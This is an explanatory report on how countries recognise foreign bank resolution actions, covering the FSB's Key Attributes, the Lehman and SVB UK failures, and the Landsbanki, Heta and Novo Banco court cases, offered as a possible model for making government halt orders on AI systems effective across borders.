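# Cross-border recognition of bank resolution actions as a template for AI halt orders

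## How a bank emergency order works and why it stops at the border

In a bank resolution, a public authority deals with a failing bank outside ordinary insolvency so that the bank's essential services continue. The authority can sell the bank, cut its debts or freeze its contracts, often within a weekend. These powers come from national law, but a large bank borrows and trades in dozens of countries. Cross-border recognition is the legal step by which one country gives effect to another's resolution action. Regulators have worked on it since 2011, and the methods they tried are a possible model for making a government order to halt an AI system effective abroad.

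### Why a large bank does not go into ordinary insolvency

When an ordinary company fails, an insolvency court or administrator freezes its debts, sells what it owns and pays the creditors in order of rank, which can take years. Unlike a failed retailer's customers, who can shop elsewhere in the meantime, a failed bank's customers may be unable to pay their staff or their rent. The Bank of England explained in a January 2026 speech that insolvency makes creditors bear the cost of failure, but that authorities cannot use it where they need to be certain in advance that critical services will continue.

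In 2008 most governments had no way to handle a failing bank except insolvency or rescue, so they chose rescue. The British government put £137 billion of public money directly into its banks and guaranteed a further £1,029 billion, according to Cull's *Being ready for cross-border resolution* (2026), an account of recent practice at the Bank of England. Resolution keeps a bank's services running, as a rescue does, but shareholders and investors take the losses.

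An authority can do this by transfer, which means selling the bank to a private buyer or moving its business to a bridge bank, a temporary bank that the authority owns. The largest banks may have no buyer, so the Bank of England expects to use bail-in for them, which means writing down the failing bank's debts or converting them into shares. Suppose a bank has debts of €95 billion and its assets fall from €100 billion to €92 billion, so that it owes €3 billion more than it owns. The authority cancels the old shares and converts €10 billion of the bank's bonds into new shares. The bank's debts drop to €85 billion, which is €7 billion less than its assets, so it is solvent again, and the former bondholders own it. The bank stays open throughout, and depositors lose nothing.

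The arithmetic works only if the bank has enough debt that can absorb losses and the cut to that debt holds everywhere. British rules address the first condition by requiring the largest banks to keep such debt and capital in place beforehand, and the total now exceeds £430 billion. The second condition is harder to meet.

### The resolution weekend

Authorities prefer to act over a weekend, while markets are closed and depositors and traders have the least opportunity to run. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the US resolution authority for banks, normally has a lead time of 90 to 100 days, according to its article on Lehman Brothers (FDIC, 2011). During that time, it values the bank's assets and lets possible buyers inspect them under a confidentiality agreement. A sudden run can shrink the lead time to hours.

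Silicon Valley Bank suffered a run in March 2023, and the panic spread to its British subsidiary, SVB UK, where customers withdrew £2.9 billion, or 30 percent of deposits, in one day. On the afternoon of Friday 10 March, the US authorities told the Bank of England that they were about to close the American parent. That evening the Bank announced that it would ask a court to put SVB UK into insolvency unless something changed. Cull calculates that the deposit insurance scheme would then have paid out £306 million of the £6.7 billion in deposits within seven days. Depositors would have had to wait for the liquidation to recover any of the other 95 percent, and many of the technology companies that banked there might have failed before it finished, even if the final losses were small.

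Buyers came forward over the weekend, and by Saturday evening a sale looked workable. The Bank used its resolution powers to write off SVB UK's regulatory capital instruments (the shares and debt that rank first for losses) and sell the company to HSBC for £1. The parties finished the deal by 7am on Monday, and customers could use their accounts as usual.

A bail-in follows the same calendar but continues past Monday. The Bank of England's *Operational guide to bail-in resolution* divides the process into contingency planning, the resolution weekend and a "bail-in period" afterwards. During that period, the bank in resolution is open and its former bondholders hold provisional interests that can later become shares.

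Two authorities had to work together over SVB. The FDIC was the home authority, which is the authority in the country where a banking group has its headquarters. The Bank of England was a host authority, which is one in a country where the group has branches, subsidiaries or contracts. The British side was comparatively simple because SVB UK was a subsidiary, a separate British company, so the Bank could use its own powers on it directly. A branch, however, is legally part of the foreign parent, and a debt the parent owes to a British lender is the parent's own obligation. In both cases the home authority gives the order, and the host country has to decide whether to honour it.

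### Lehman Brothers and the missing stay

Speed matters in resolution partly because of a bank's contracts with other financial firms. Many of these are derivatives, contracts whose payments depend on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. They usually contain an early termination right, which lets one party end the trade when the other fails. A pension fund that has an interest-rate swap with a bank can cancel it when the bank goes bankrupt and claim what the swap was worth. Derivatives often also contain a cross-default right, which lets a party end a trade with one company because an affiliated company has failed. With this right, the pension fund can cancel a swap with a solvent subsidiary if the parent files for bankruptcy.

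A stay is a temporary ban on using these rights. If the authority imposes one on Friday night, the pension fund has to keep its swap until, say, Monday evening, and by then a healthy buyer may have taken it over.

Lehman Brothers failed without an emergency order. The American investment bank had 209 registered subsidiaries in 21 countries when its parent company filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. US bankruptcy law stops most creditors from collecting once a company files, but Congress had exempted derivatives, on the theory that letting firms get out of them quickly would keep one failure from spreading to others. *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers* (2014), by Fleming and Sarkar, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that Lehman was party to more than 900,000 derivative trades, though its own estate gave totals ranging from 906,000 to 1,178,000.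 By 13 November, 733,000 of the trades had ended.

Cross-default caused many of the terminations. Lehman's main derivatives subsidiary did not file for bankruptcy until 3 October, but the parent had guaranteed almost all of the group's derivatives. Under the industry's standard contract, the parent's filing therefore counted as a default on the subsidiary's trades too, and about 80 percent of the subsidiary's counterparties terminated within five weeks. According to the FDIC, Lehman's US brokerage was left exposed to price movements it had not meant to bet on, because it held positions that offset risks elsewhere in the group and those risks were now gone.

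Counterparties that Lehman owed money had good reason to terminate their contracts and claim what they were owed, while most of those that owed Lehman money left their contracts open and stopped paying, citing its default. Even when a trade was terminated, the two sides had to agree on what it had been worth in a market where few people were trading. Lehman had settled 6 percent of its derivative contracts by July 2009 and 84 percent by the end of 2012.

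How much this cost is less certain than how quickly it happened. Fleming and Sarkar cite the bankruptcy examiner's report, which attributes a loss of as much as $75 billion to the abruptness of the filing, including 70 percent of derivatives receivables worth $48 billion. They also record the opposing view, from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, that the estate lost little on derivatives because its counterparties had at first claimed too much. The GAO's *Financial Company Bankruptcies* (2013) drew on discussions with legal and financial experts, two of whom attributed part of the apparent loss to overstated claims that the courts later threw out. Another expert had expected the terminations to set off a crisis across the derivatives markets. None occurred, but he could not tell whether this was because of the exemption or because Lehman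 had only about 5 percent of the market.

The best later estimate covers the whole US bankruptcy of the parent and its affiliates. Erin Denison, Fleming and Sarkar estimated in a 2019 post on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, that the bankruptcy destroyed between $46 billion and $63 billion in value, or 15 to 21 percent of Lehman's assets before it failed. That total includes up to $23 billion lost by companies that had relied on Lehman to sell their shares, up to $19 billion in indirect costs to Lehman's own business, $15 billion from creditors having their money tied up for years, and $6 billion in fees and expenses. Lehman is good evidence that counterparties will leave within weeks if nothing stops them, but it is much weaker evidence of how much their leaving costs, because the estimate does not isolate the derivative terminations.

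Legislators addressed the first point in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. When the FDIC takes over a large financial company, the company's counterparties must wait one business day before terminating their contracts, while the FDIC tries to transfer those contracts to a buyer or a bridge company. The FDIC must transfer all of a counterparty's contracts or none, so it cannot keep the profitable trades and abandon the rest.

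### A German order in a New York court

A stay or a bail-in is an act of one state, but it often affects contracts governed by the law of another. Every commercial contract has a governing law, the national law that determines its meaning and effect, and the parties usually choose it themselves. For example, a Brazilian company and a Japanese bank can agree that English law governs their loan.

Suppose a German bank has borrowed $100 million from an investment fund in New York, under a contract governed by New York law. The bank fails, and over a weekend the German resolution authority cuts the debt to $40 million. The reduction is binding in Germany, but the fund sues in New York for the full $100 million. It argues that New York law governs the debt, that it never agreed to a reduction, and that a German official has no power to change New York law. If the judge agrees, the fund can pursue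 the bank's assets in New York, and other holders of New York debt have reason to sue too. The bank then loses the $60 million that the authority had counted on to rebuild its capital, and creditors with German contracts bear a loss that the fund avoids.

Matthias Lehmann's *Bail-in and Private International Law* (2016) describes a structural weakness in resolution, which arises because states with territorially limited powers act against groups whose assets and dealings lie in many countries. The weakness affects debts and derivatives but not shares. The law of the bank's own country governs its shares, so a resolution authority can wipe out foreign shareholders as effectively as domestic ones.

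The German bank could reply that the debt is located in Germany. US courts are slower to question what a foreign government does to property on its own soil, so they have sometimes had to decide where a seized or cancelled debt is located. In decisions from the 1970s that Lehmann cites, they placed the debt where the debtor lives, which here means Germany. But in a 1985 case, Allied Bank, the court also gave weight to the creditor's home, and it did so to protect the claims of American banks. The fund's lawyers would certainly cite that case. Nobody advising the German authority on a Friday night could promise how the dispute would end, and that uncertainty is damaging when the aim is to calm markets by Monday. Lehman's collapse had already shown that the choice of court can matter, because American and British courts, according to the GAO, ruled in opposite ways on the same contracts.

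### Three routes across the border

Inside the European Union, recognition is automatic. A 2014 directive requires member states to give effect to one another's resolution measures without a separate decision by the host state. If French law had governed the fund's loan, a French court would have had to accept the German cut. This is the strongest form of recognition and the hardest to obtain, because it rests on a shared body of law that few countries outside the Union would accept. But Lehmann found that member states had written the directive into national law in different ways, and that the first court cases had exposed flaws.

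Statutory recognition means that the host country's legislation gives effect to a foreign resolution action, generally after a review in the host country. In Britain, the Bank of England decides, with the Treasury's approval, and may refuse only on grounds listed in the statute. In the United States and Japan, the courts decide, so the German authority in the example would need an American judge to agree quickly. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, calls for fast recognition procedures, but a host country that can review an order can also refuse it.

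With contractual recognition, the creditor agrees in advance to be bound by a foreign authority's resolution action. If the fund's loan had contained such a clause, the New York judge would be enforcing a New York contract in which the fund had accepted the risk of a cut, and would not have to decide whether a German order can override New York law. British regulators already require banks to include such terms in certain contracts governed by foreign law. The method needs no treaty or new statute in the host country, but it binds only those who have signed, and a creditor has little reason to sign away a right without some incentive.

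Even with a signature, some obstacles remain. A British bail-in would give American bondholders new interests in exchange for their bonds, and US law normally requires companies to register securities before offering them, which no one can do in a weekend. The Bank of England therefore obtained a letter from the US Securities and Exchange Commission assuring it that the commission would not recommend enforcement action over such an exchange, according to MPA's *Bank of England updates bank failure playbook* (2026). Lehmann doubts that understandings between regulators are enough. He thinks the effectiveness of resolution ultimately depends on the courts, and he would like a model law that countries could adopt.

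### AI halt orders

An AI halt order is a government order to stop or suspend the training or operation of an AI system. A bank stay, by contrast, requires counterparties to continue their contracts. The chips may be in one country, the company that operates them in a second and the AI's developer in a third, so the government that issues the order may have no authority over the people able to carry it out. If the operator complies anyway and cuts off a customer, the customer can sue for breach of contract, and a court applying another country's law may give the order no more weight than the New York judge gave the German one.

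## The Financial Stability Board's Key Attributes and 2015 Principles

Governments first tried to close this gap for banks with an international standard that has no legal force. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which wrote it, brings together finance ministries, central banks, regulators and international organisations. The FSB says its recommendations have consensus support across countries, but it has no power to enforce them, and a parliament that ignores the standard breaks no treaty. The current edition, *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2024), opens with a notice that the board's decisions "shall not be binding or give rise to any legal rights or obligations".

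In 2009 the G20 leaders called for tools to resolve international financial groups. The FSB (2011) published proposals in July 2011 and took comments until 2 September. Its members adopted the final version in October, and the G20 leaders endorsed it in Cannes on 3–4 November as "a new international standard for resolution regimes". The standard consists of twelve Key Attributes, each describing a feature that the FSB thinks every country's resolution regime should have. The FSB has since added guidance in annexes, most recently in 2024, but it has never changed the wording of the twelve.

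### A stay with limits

Under Key Attribute 4.2, a bank's entry into resolution should not by itself entitle a counterparty to end a contract, provided the bank keeps performing its obligations. Where counterparties can still terminate on that ground, Key Attribute 4.3 calls for the resolution authority to have the power to suspend, or "stay", their right to do so. A legislature can make the stay automatic or leave the decision to the authority, but counterparties must be able to tell when the stay begins and ends.

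Key Attribute 4.3 also protects the counterparty. The stay should be short, and the FSB gives two business days as an example. It blocks only terminations based solely on the resolution. For example, if a stay runs from Friday evening until the end of Tuesday and the bank fails to deliver collateral due on Monday afternoon, a pension fund that has a swap with the bank can terminate the swap at once.

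A legislature can write all this into its own law without consulting anyone. But the pension fund's contract may be governed by another country's law, and a court there may not recognize the stay.

### What a host country's law should allow

Key Attribute 7 addresses that difficulty mostly through standards for host countries' statutes. The law should empower the local authority to cooperate with foreign ones and strongly encourage it to do so. It should not trigger automatic local action because a foreign authority has intervened. For instance, a statute that closed a local branch as soon as its parent entered resolution could wreck a sale that the home authority had arranged over the weekend. National law also should not discriminate against creditors because of their nationality or where their claim is payable.

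The host authority also needs powers over the local branches of foreign banks so that it can help the home authority. For example, if the home authority has set up a bridge bank, the host can order the branch's property transferred to that bank.

The central provision is Key Attribute 7.5, which calls for "transparent and expedited processes to give effect to foreign resolution measures". A country can set up a recognition process, in which the foreign measure takes effect locally, or it can use its own resolution powers to produce the same result. In the earlier example of the German bank and the New York fund, recognition would give the German cut to the debt legal effect in the United States. Under the second approach, an American authority would make a matching cut under American law.

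The FSB set no deadline for this process. "Expedited" could mean an hour or a month, and a bank in resolution may have only a weekend. Key Attribute 7.5 also leaves open whether an official or a judge decides, which is one reason the British, American and Japanese systems differ so much. To keep litigation from undoing a resolution, the FSB says elsewhere in the standard that courts should compensate people whom an authority has wronged but should not reverse a measure it took lawfully and in good faith. Officials should also have legal protection when they act in support of a foreign resolution.

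A legislature that recognized foreign resolution actions without keeping some right to refuse would give foreign officials unlimited power over local contracts. Recognition under Key Attribute 7.5 depends on creditors being treated fairly, so a host could refuse if the German authority cut the claims of New York bondholders and spared Germans who held the same bonds. Under Key Attribute 7.3, a host authority may also act on its own if the home authority does nothing or takes too little account of the host's financial stability. The FSB reserves this for exceptional cases and expects the host to notify and consult the home authority first. Lawyers have also proposed letting a host refuse because of the cost to its taxpayers. These exceptions need narrow wording because almost any bail-in hurts somebody in the host country.

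### Crisis management groups and cooperation agreements

A right of refusal is less dangerous if the two authorities have already agreed what they will do. Key Attribute 8 therefore calls for a crisis management group for each of the largest international financial firms, including every global systemically important bank (G-SIB) on the FSB's annual list. Its members include the home authority, the most important host authorities, central banks, supervisors, finance ministries and the bodies that run guarantee schemes. They review the firm's resolution plan and look for obstacles before a crisis. Legislatures need to let their officials share confidential information with foreign colleagues and to protect what they receive in return.

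Key Attribute 9 adds a written cooperation agreement for each firm. The agreement sets out who does what before and during a crisis, and how each authority will inform and consult the others before it acts. It should also explain, in an appropriate level of detail, how a bail-in or a bridge bank would work across borders. Top officials should meet at least once a year to review the strategy. The law must give the resolution authority the power to enter such agreements. The existence of these agreements should be public, though their contents need not be.

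The bank failures of 2023 partly tested the groups. The FSB's *2025 Resolution Report* (2026) found that communication inside them was generally effective, but that authorities outside them had trouble getting timely information. A small country may host a branch that matters a great deal locally and still have no seat in the group. Its markets may also be the first to open on Monday, so its officials face questions before anyone else. In 2015 the FSB had issued guidance for such hosts, including a way to assess how important the foreign bank is to them, but few had used it. Communication worked better where authorities had set up channels in calmer times and had been able to settle confidentiality agreements in advance.

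Even a good cooperation agreement binds only the authorities that make it, not the New York fund or the judge who hears the fund's claim.

### From the Key Attributes to the 2015 Principles

By 2013 the G20 leaders had recognised that legal uncertainty remained. At their St Petersburg summit that year, they committed to removing obstacles to cross-border resolution and asked the FSB for proposals. The FSB opened a consultation on 29 September 2014 (FSB, 2014). It suggested provisions for countries to consider including in a recognition statute. It also proposed contract clauses for stays on financial contracts and for the bail-in of debt issued under foreign law, the two cases where recognition mattered most.

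The FSB published the final text, *Principles for Cross-border Effectiveness of Resolution Actions*, on 3 November 2015. It wrote the principles for banks, but thought many of the legal issues were also relevant to other financial institutions. The FSB said recognition is needed when a bank in resolution has a branch or subsidiary in another country, or when it has no establishment there but holds assets there or has contracts under that country's law. A recognition statute that covered only branches would therefore not cover the New York fund's loan if the German bank had taken out the loan directly from Frankfurt.

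The FSB preferred statutes, but it called contractual recognition "critical" until countries adopted them and thought clauses could remain useful afterwards. A clause can take effect before a parliament passes a statute, and once the statute exists, the clause gives a court a second reason to accept the foreign measure.

### Objections to relying on contracts

The FSB received 26 comment letters on its proposals. Its *Overview of Responses to the Public Consultation* (2015) reports that respondents generally welcomed the proposals, and that many stressed that cross-border recognition was fundamental to resolution. Objections in individual letters concerned how much contracts could achieve and who should bear the burden if governments did not legislate.

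Deutsche Bank accepted that firms could help through their contracts but called this "no substitute" for support in statute and regulation. It also opposed forcing banks to make intrusive structural changes when the real obstacle was that countries had not implemented the Key Attributes or had not tried hard enough to agree. The bank had an interest in avoiding expensive reorganisation, but it was right that no bank can enact a recognition statute.

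Schwarcz (2014), in a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, argued that statutes would remove obstacles more effectively than contracts. Bank trade associations were more open to contracts. The International Banking Federation (IBFed 2014) saw a role for contractual approaches alongside the formal processes in Key Attribute 7. The Institute of International Finance (IIF) and the GFMA, another financial industry body, wrote jointly that they accepted contractual solutions but wanted statutes adopted early and more emphasis on crisis management groups and cooperation agreements.

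Investment funds are often the counterparties whose rights a stay would suspend. Their trade body, ICI Global, pointed out that three years after the G20 endorsed the Key Attributes, only six countries had resolution regimes consistent with them. It also repeated the FSB's admission that nothing yet ensured those regimes would be enforced across borders. A fund that signed a recognition clause in 2014 might have agreed to accept orders from a foreign authority whose powers did not yet meet the Key Attributes.

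The final Principles kept the preference for statutes over contracts, as these respondents wanted. But the Principles could not make any legislature act, so cross-border recognition relied heavily on contracts. The best-known result is the ISDA resolution stay protocols, standard texts through which financial firms accept foreign stays across their existing contracts.

### Peer review and published tables

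The FSB's influence comes from public commitments and from checking whether members keep them. G20 leaders had endorsed the Key Attributes by name, so a finance minister whose country fell behind was failing to do what the head of government had promised. FSB members have also committed to periodic peer reviews. Finextra's *FSB recommends that Spanish financial sector further enhances its cyber resilience* notes this commitment in connection with Spain, which volunteered for a review in 2025.

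In a thematic review, officials from several countries examine how all FSB members have dealt with one subject. For the FSB's *Second peer review report on resolution regimes*, an official of the Bank of Spain led a team that included members from Germany and Brazil. They drafted a report for an FSB committee to discuss.

The FSB also publishes a table of which powers each jurisdiction has. The latest version, in the 2025 Resolution Report, covers 25 jurisdictions as of 30 September 2025. Five of its eight columns cover the powers to transfer a bank's business, set up a bridge bank, carry out a bail-in, impose a stay and deal with holding companies. The other three cover recovery planning, resolution planning and the power to make banks change their structure to make them easier to resolve. No column covers the recognition of foreign resolution measures.

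The FSB relied largely on what national authorities reported about themselves, and it warned that having a power does not guarantee that a resolution will work. The table's notes qualify several entries. China and Singapore generally exclude senior debt (debt that ranks ahead of other bonds) from bail-in unless its terms provide for conversion or bail-in. India's relevant powers do not extend to state-owned banks. Brazil and Türkiye were still preparing reforms on stays.

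The FSB's 2025 questionnaire on whether G-SIBs could go through resolution also has no separate heading for recognition, although it has one for stays. A country can therefore look complete in the table even if its courts have no clear way to recognize a foreign bail-in. The FSB's report lists cross-border legal recognition among the matters that still need attention, and its task force on executing bail-ins is studying recognition along with securities law.

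The peer review of October 2026 suggests that a table of powers can leave out a lot. It covered public backstop funding, which is temporary state money for a bank in resolution. A bail-in can make a bank solvent again, but the bank may still run out of cash if depositors and lenders stay nervous. In February, the FSB's *Thematic Peer Review on Public Sector Backstop Funding Mechanisms* (2026) set the terms for reviewers to test members against Key Attribute 6, on funding, and related guidance from 2016. The FSB announced the results on 9 October.

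In the Financial Stability Board's assessment of how 19 jurisdictions handle bank crises, only the United States, Britain, Japan and Hong Kong fully complied, according to *FSB评估全球银行危机处置机制 多地获“重大不合规”评级* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news outlet Caixin. Many of the others were rated materially non-compliant. In China, two safety funds were below their target size, and the central bank had not finished the practical arrangements for lending to the deposit insurance fund. Wood's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with the FSB's John Schindler, lists the European Union among the other jurisdictions with a failing grade.

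The annual table has no column for backstop funding or recognition. In January 2026 the FSB wrote that most jurisdictions had aligned their resolution regimes with the Key Attributes, but nine months later a closer look at one of the twelve Key Attributes found full compliance in about a fifth of the jurisdictions. The table therefore can't be used to tell whether the results for recognition would be better or worse.

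### Soft law or a model law

These standards are often called soft law, because governments follow them without any legal duty to do so. Lehmann expects the courts to make the final decision and considers soft law insufficient. He wants a more stable and uniform text, either a legislative guide or, ideally, a model law, which is a draft statute that each country can enact with or without changes. If many countries used the same wording, judges could learn from decisions in other countries, and lawyers could predict outcomes with more confidence.

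Some bankers had considered going further. The IIF's *Making Resolution Robust* (2012) suggested that the ultimate goal might be an international convention, although the institute believed that the tools for cross-border resolution already existed.

Soft law was faster. The Key Attributes went from public consultation to G20 endorsement in under four months. Lehmann mentions a treaty from July 2006 on which country's law applies to securities held through banks and brokers. It had still not entered into force when he wrote ten years later. A convention on bank resolution, which would have affected taxpayers' money and creditors' rights, could easily have taken as long. The Key Attributes gave governments that were already rewriting their banking laws a common list of powers to adopt.

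The FSB agreed its text quickly, but recognition needs legislation. It called for recognition procedures in the Key Attributes in 2011, and in 2015 it was still recommending contracts to make up for missing statutes. Lehmann's model law would have had to pass through the same parliaments, so it would probably not have closed the gap sooner. It would, however, have made the laws more consistent among the countries that did legislate.

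Neither approach does much to change the host country's incentives. Giving its own authority the power to carry out a bail-in offers a government a way to avoid paying for the next bank failure, whereas recognising a foreign bail-in may mean imposing losses on its own citizens to help rescue another country's bank. Lehmann cites a report by a group of bank regulators who expected national authorities, in most cases, to try to minimise losses to the depositors, creditors and taxpayers they answer to. A model law would improve the wording available to a legislature without giving it a stronger reason to accept those losses.

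## Landsbanki, Heta and Novo Banco: European courts and foreign bank measures

In 2001, European Union governments agreed to accept one another's measures against failing banks, even when their own citizens bore the losses. They did so in *Directive 2001/24/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), which covers the reorganisation and winding up of credit institutions, the EU's term for banks. Agreement took a long time, since the procedure number in the European Parliament's *Credit institutions*, an official summary of the law, dates from 1985. Member states had until May 2004 to apply the directive. Courts have since had to decide whether it covers measures that Iceland, Austria and Portugal took against failed banks.

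### Automatic effect under the 2001 directive

Only the authorities of a bank's home state, the one that licensed it, can decide on a reorganisation measure for the bank, including its branches in other member states. The directive defines a reorganisation measure as one meant to preserve or restore a bank's finances that could affect the existing rights of third parties. Examples are a suspension of payments, a ban on enforcing debts and a reduction of claims. Under Article 3, such a measure applies throughout the EU "without any further formalities" as soon as it takes effect in the home state.

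Suppose Spain suspends a Spanish bank's payments at 8pm on a Friday. A Belgian creditor cannot seize the bank's money in Brussels on Saturday morning, even if Belgian law contains no power to suspend a bank's payments. Spain normally has to publish a notice in the EU's Official Journal and in two newspapers in each host state, but the suspension binds creditors before the notice appears, whether or not they have heard about it.

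Article 9 gives the same automatic effect to winding-up proceedings, in which an authority or court liquidates the bank. Ramos and Solana (2020) point out in *Bank Resolution and Creditor Distribution* that the rules for banks go further than the EU's general insolvency rules. Unlike an ordinary company, a bank cannot face a second set of insolvency proceedings in another country where it does business.

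The directive makes exceptions. A Belgian lender with a mortgage on the Spanish bank's Brussels office keeps its rights, because the directive does not affect security over assets in other member states. Local law also still governs employment contracts, land and lawsuits already under way. Netting agreements, which let two firms combine all their trades into a single sum, follow the law of the contract, although stays have overridden this exception since 2014. No article lets a court refuse a measure simply because it considers the measure unfair.

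The 2014 directive on bank resolution added bail-in, bridge banks and the other resolution tools to the 2001 directive's definition of a reorganisation measure. It also extended the 2001 directive to some non-bank companies that fall within the scope of the 2014 law. Article 66 of the 2014 directive bars creditors from using their own country's law to challenge a transfer or a bail-in, so they must rely on the law of the state that took the measure.

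An administrator appointed by the home state can act in other member states but may not use force or rule on legal disputes there. If a creditor ignores a measure, a local judge therefore has to decide whether the directive applies.

### Landsbanki and the French attachments

Landsbanki was one of the Icelandic banks that collapsed in 2008. Iceland is outside the EU but belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends much of EU law, including the 2001 directive, to Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. *Inside Story Iceland*, an account of the banks' liquidation, describes Icelandic law as inadequate for bankruptcies on that scale. Iceland's parliament amended the law on financial companies several times after October 2008, partly to implement the directive.

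Frédéric Giraux, a creditor of Landsbanki (later renamed LBI), had obtained two attachments against the bank in France. An attachment freezes a debtor's property so that it is available to pay a particular creditor. On 5 December 2008 the Reykjavik District Court granted Landsbanki a moratorium, which suspended its obligation to pay. According to LBI (2013), a new act of parliament started winding-up proceedings on 22 April 2009, while the moratorium was still running. Icelandic law prohibited legal action against a company under a moratorium, and the prohibition also applied to attachments that creditors had already obtained.

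The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether France had to accept this. The directive covers measures taken by "administrative or judicial authorities". Brown (2014), in *LBI hf v Kepler Capital Markets SA [2013] EUECJ C-85/12* identifies the first question as whether measures under the Icelandic legislation qualified, since a parliament is neither an administrative authority nor a court. The other question was whether the attachments counted as lawsuits already under way, in which case French law would determine what happened to them.

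The Court of Justice ruled for Landsbanki on both points on 24 October 2013. The Icelandic legislation applied to the bank only because a court had granted it a moratorium, and the Court of Justice held that this combination of statute and court order qualified for automatic recognition. It also held that the measure had to be recognised even though creditors could not challenge the legislation itself, because the directive does not require a right to challenge and a host state cannot add that condition.

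On the second point, the court distinguished a lawsuit from the enforcement of a debt. If Giraux had been suing in a French court over whether Landsbanki owed him money, French law would have governed the moratorium's effect on that case. An attachment is a way of enforcing a debt, so Icelandic law applied. Without this distinction, a creditor who quickly froze a bank's foreign assets could be paid ahead of other creditors. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Das Zahlungsmoratorium, das die isländischen Behörden der Bank LBI bewilligt haben* (2013), a press release in German, confirms that the moratorium could apply retroactively to the French attachments.

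A year later, the EFTA Court, which handles EEA disputes for Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein, extended the reasoning to a case between Landsbanki and Merrill Lynch. As Ramos and Solana recount, Landsbanki wanted to reverse payments it had made on bonds governed by English law. The court held that Icelandic law decided whether it could. Merrill Lynch could have kept the money by proving that English law offered no way to challenge the payments, but it had not done so.

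In Landsbanki, the Court of Justice relied on a court order that had brought the legislation into operation. The judgment therefore does not establish that every act of a foreign parliament takes effect abroad. A statute that cancelled a bank's debts directly, with no decision by a court or regulator, would be a harder case.

### Heta and BayernLB

Austria's measures concerned what was left of Hypo Alpe-Adria, a failed bank. BayernLB, a public bank in Bavaria, had once owned Hypo Alpe-Adria and had lent it money. In July 2014 Austria passed a special law that cancelled some of the bank's debts, and it turned the bank into Heta Asset Resolution, a state-owned company meant to sell off the bank's assets. Heta was not legally a bank, though such companies are often called bad banks. It had no banking licence, and in autumn 2014 the Austrian Financial Market Authority (FMA) found that it had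 stopped taking deposits.

Austria's statute implementing the 2014 EU directive came into force on 1 January 2015. In March, the FMA used its powers under that statute to suspend payments on Heta's debts until 31 May 2016. Heta was then managing about €18 billion in assets, according to Mondaq's *Heta Asset Resolution AG*.

BayernLB was already trying to get its money back through the Munich regional court. Heta's main defence came from an Austrian statute on equity substitution. Under the statute, a shareholder's loan to a company in crisis can be treated as share capital, and the company may not repay it until it is financially sound again. In its statement *Equity Substitution Act (EKEG) proceedings* (Heta Asset Resolution, 2015), Heta valued its claims against BayernLB, for money it had already repaid, at €4.8 billion.

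On 8 May 2015 the Munich court ordered Heta to pay BayernLB €1.03 billion and 1.29 billion Swiss francs plus interest, about €2.3 billion in all (Retail Banker International, *Court instructs Heta to pay EUR2.3bn to Germany's BayernLB*, 2015). On equity substitution, the judges followed an expert, Peter Mülbert, who thought the rule applied only if the lender had known about the crisis. Heta objected that Austrian lawyers had never read the statute that way. The court also had to decide whether to recognise Austria's measures, because even a valid debt would not have been payable until mid-2016 if the moratorium applied in Germany.

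The German court refused to recognize Austria's measures, and Heta's legal status was central to the refusal. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *England and Germany Limit Bank Resolution Obligations* (2015), the court held that Austria had exceeded the scope of the 2014 directive by applying its resolution statute to Heta. Germany had promised to give effect only to measures within that scope.

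Ramos and Solana describe several further grounds. The court regarded the measures as liquidation rather than reorganisation, and it thought the FMA had merely carried out an act of parliament. It also declined to use an EU rule under which a court may respect certain mandatory laws of the country where a contract is to be performed, because it believed Austria was protecting its public finances, rather than financial stability, at the expense of German creditors.

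Most of these grounds are weak. The 2001 directive covers winding-up as well as reorganisation, so calling the measures a liquidation should not have defeated them. Landsbanki had shown that a measure could be based on a statute and still qualify, and in Heta's case an administrative authority had issued the moratorium. As Ramos and Solana note, the 2014 directive lists protecting public funds among the aims of resolution.

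The objection that Heta was not a bank is stronger. Ramos and Solana reply that the 2001 directive applies to winding-up proceedings "concerning" a bank, and that Heta's proceedings concerned Hypo Alpe-Adria. This reading is possible, but it would require a German court to treat Heta as the bank it used to be rather than the company Austria had turned it into. Austria had chosen to continue the wind-down in a company without a banking licence, and then relied on rules written mainly for licensed companies.

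Lehmann has less sympathy for Austria and calls its treatment of creditors abusive and discriminating. In a decision dated 3 July 2015, Austria's own constitutional court annulled the special law of 2014 because the law discriminated unfairly between creditors. The FMA's moratorium rested on a different statute and remained in force, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2015).

Four days after the date of that decision, the finance ministers of Austria and Bavaria signed a memorandum proposing to settle all the litigation. According to the Bavarian government's *Söder und Schelling unterzeichnen Memorandum of Understanding über Vergleich* (2015), Austria would pay Bavaria €1.23 billion, and BayernLB would take part in Heta's liquidation as an ordinary creditor. Bavaria would repay Austria as BayernLB received its share of the liquidation, but Bavaria was guaranteed at least €1.23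 billion overall, a little over half of what the court had awarded BayernLB. The memorandum committed the governments to work for a settlement, which BayernLB and Heta still had to conclude.

No higher German court overturned the Munich judgment. Heta announced an appeal on the day of the ruling, but Ramos and Solana write that there was no appeal in the end and that the decision became final. The dispute therefore ended up with two finance ministries, an outcome that recognition rules are supposed to prevent.

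### Novo Banco and the Oak loan

The Portuguese case began on 30 June 2014, when Oak Finance, a Luxembourg company, agreed to lend about $835 million to the bank Banco Espírito Santo (BES). Goldman Sachs arranged the loan. English law governed the contract, which gave English courts exclusive jurisdiction over any dispute. Oak paid out the full amount on 3 July. Within a month, BES reported half-year losses of more than $3.5 billion and asked the Bank of Portugal for emergency cash, according to the UK Supreme Court in *Goldman Sachs International v Novo Banco SA* (2018).

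On 3 August the Bank of Portugal, acting as resolution authority, created a bridge bank called Novo Banco and moved most of BES's assets and liabilities to it. Portuguese law did not allow the transfer of debts owed to anyone who held more than 2 percent of BES's shares. The Oak loan was not mentioned by name, but the totals for the transferred liabilities included it, so Novo Banco now appeared to owe the money.

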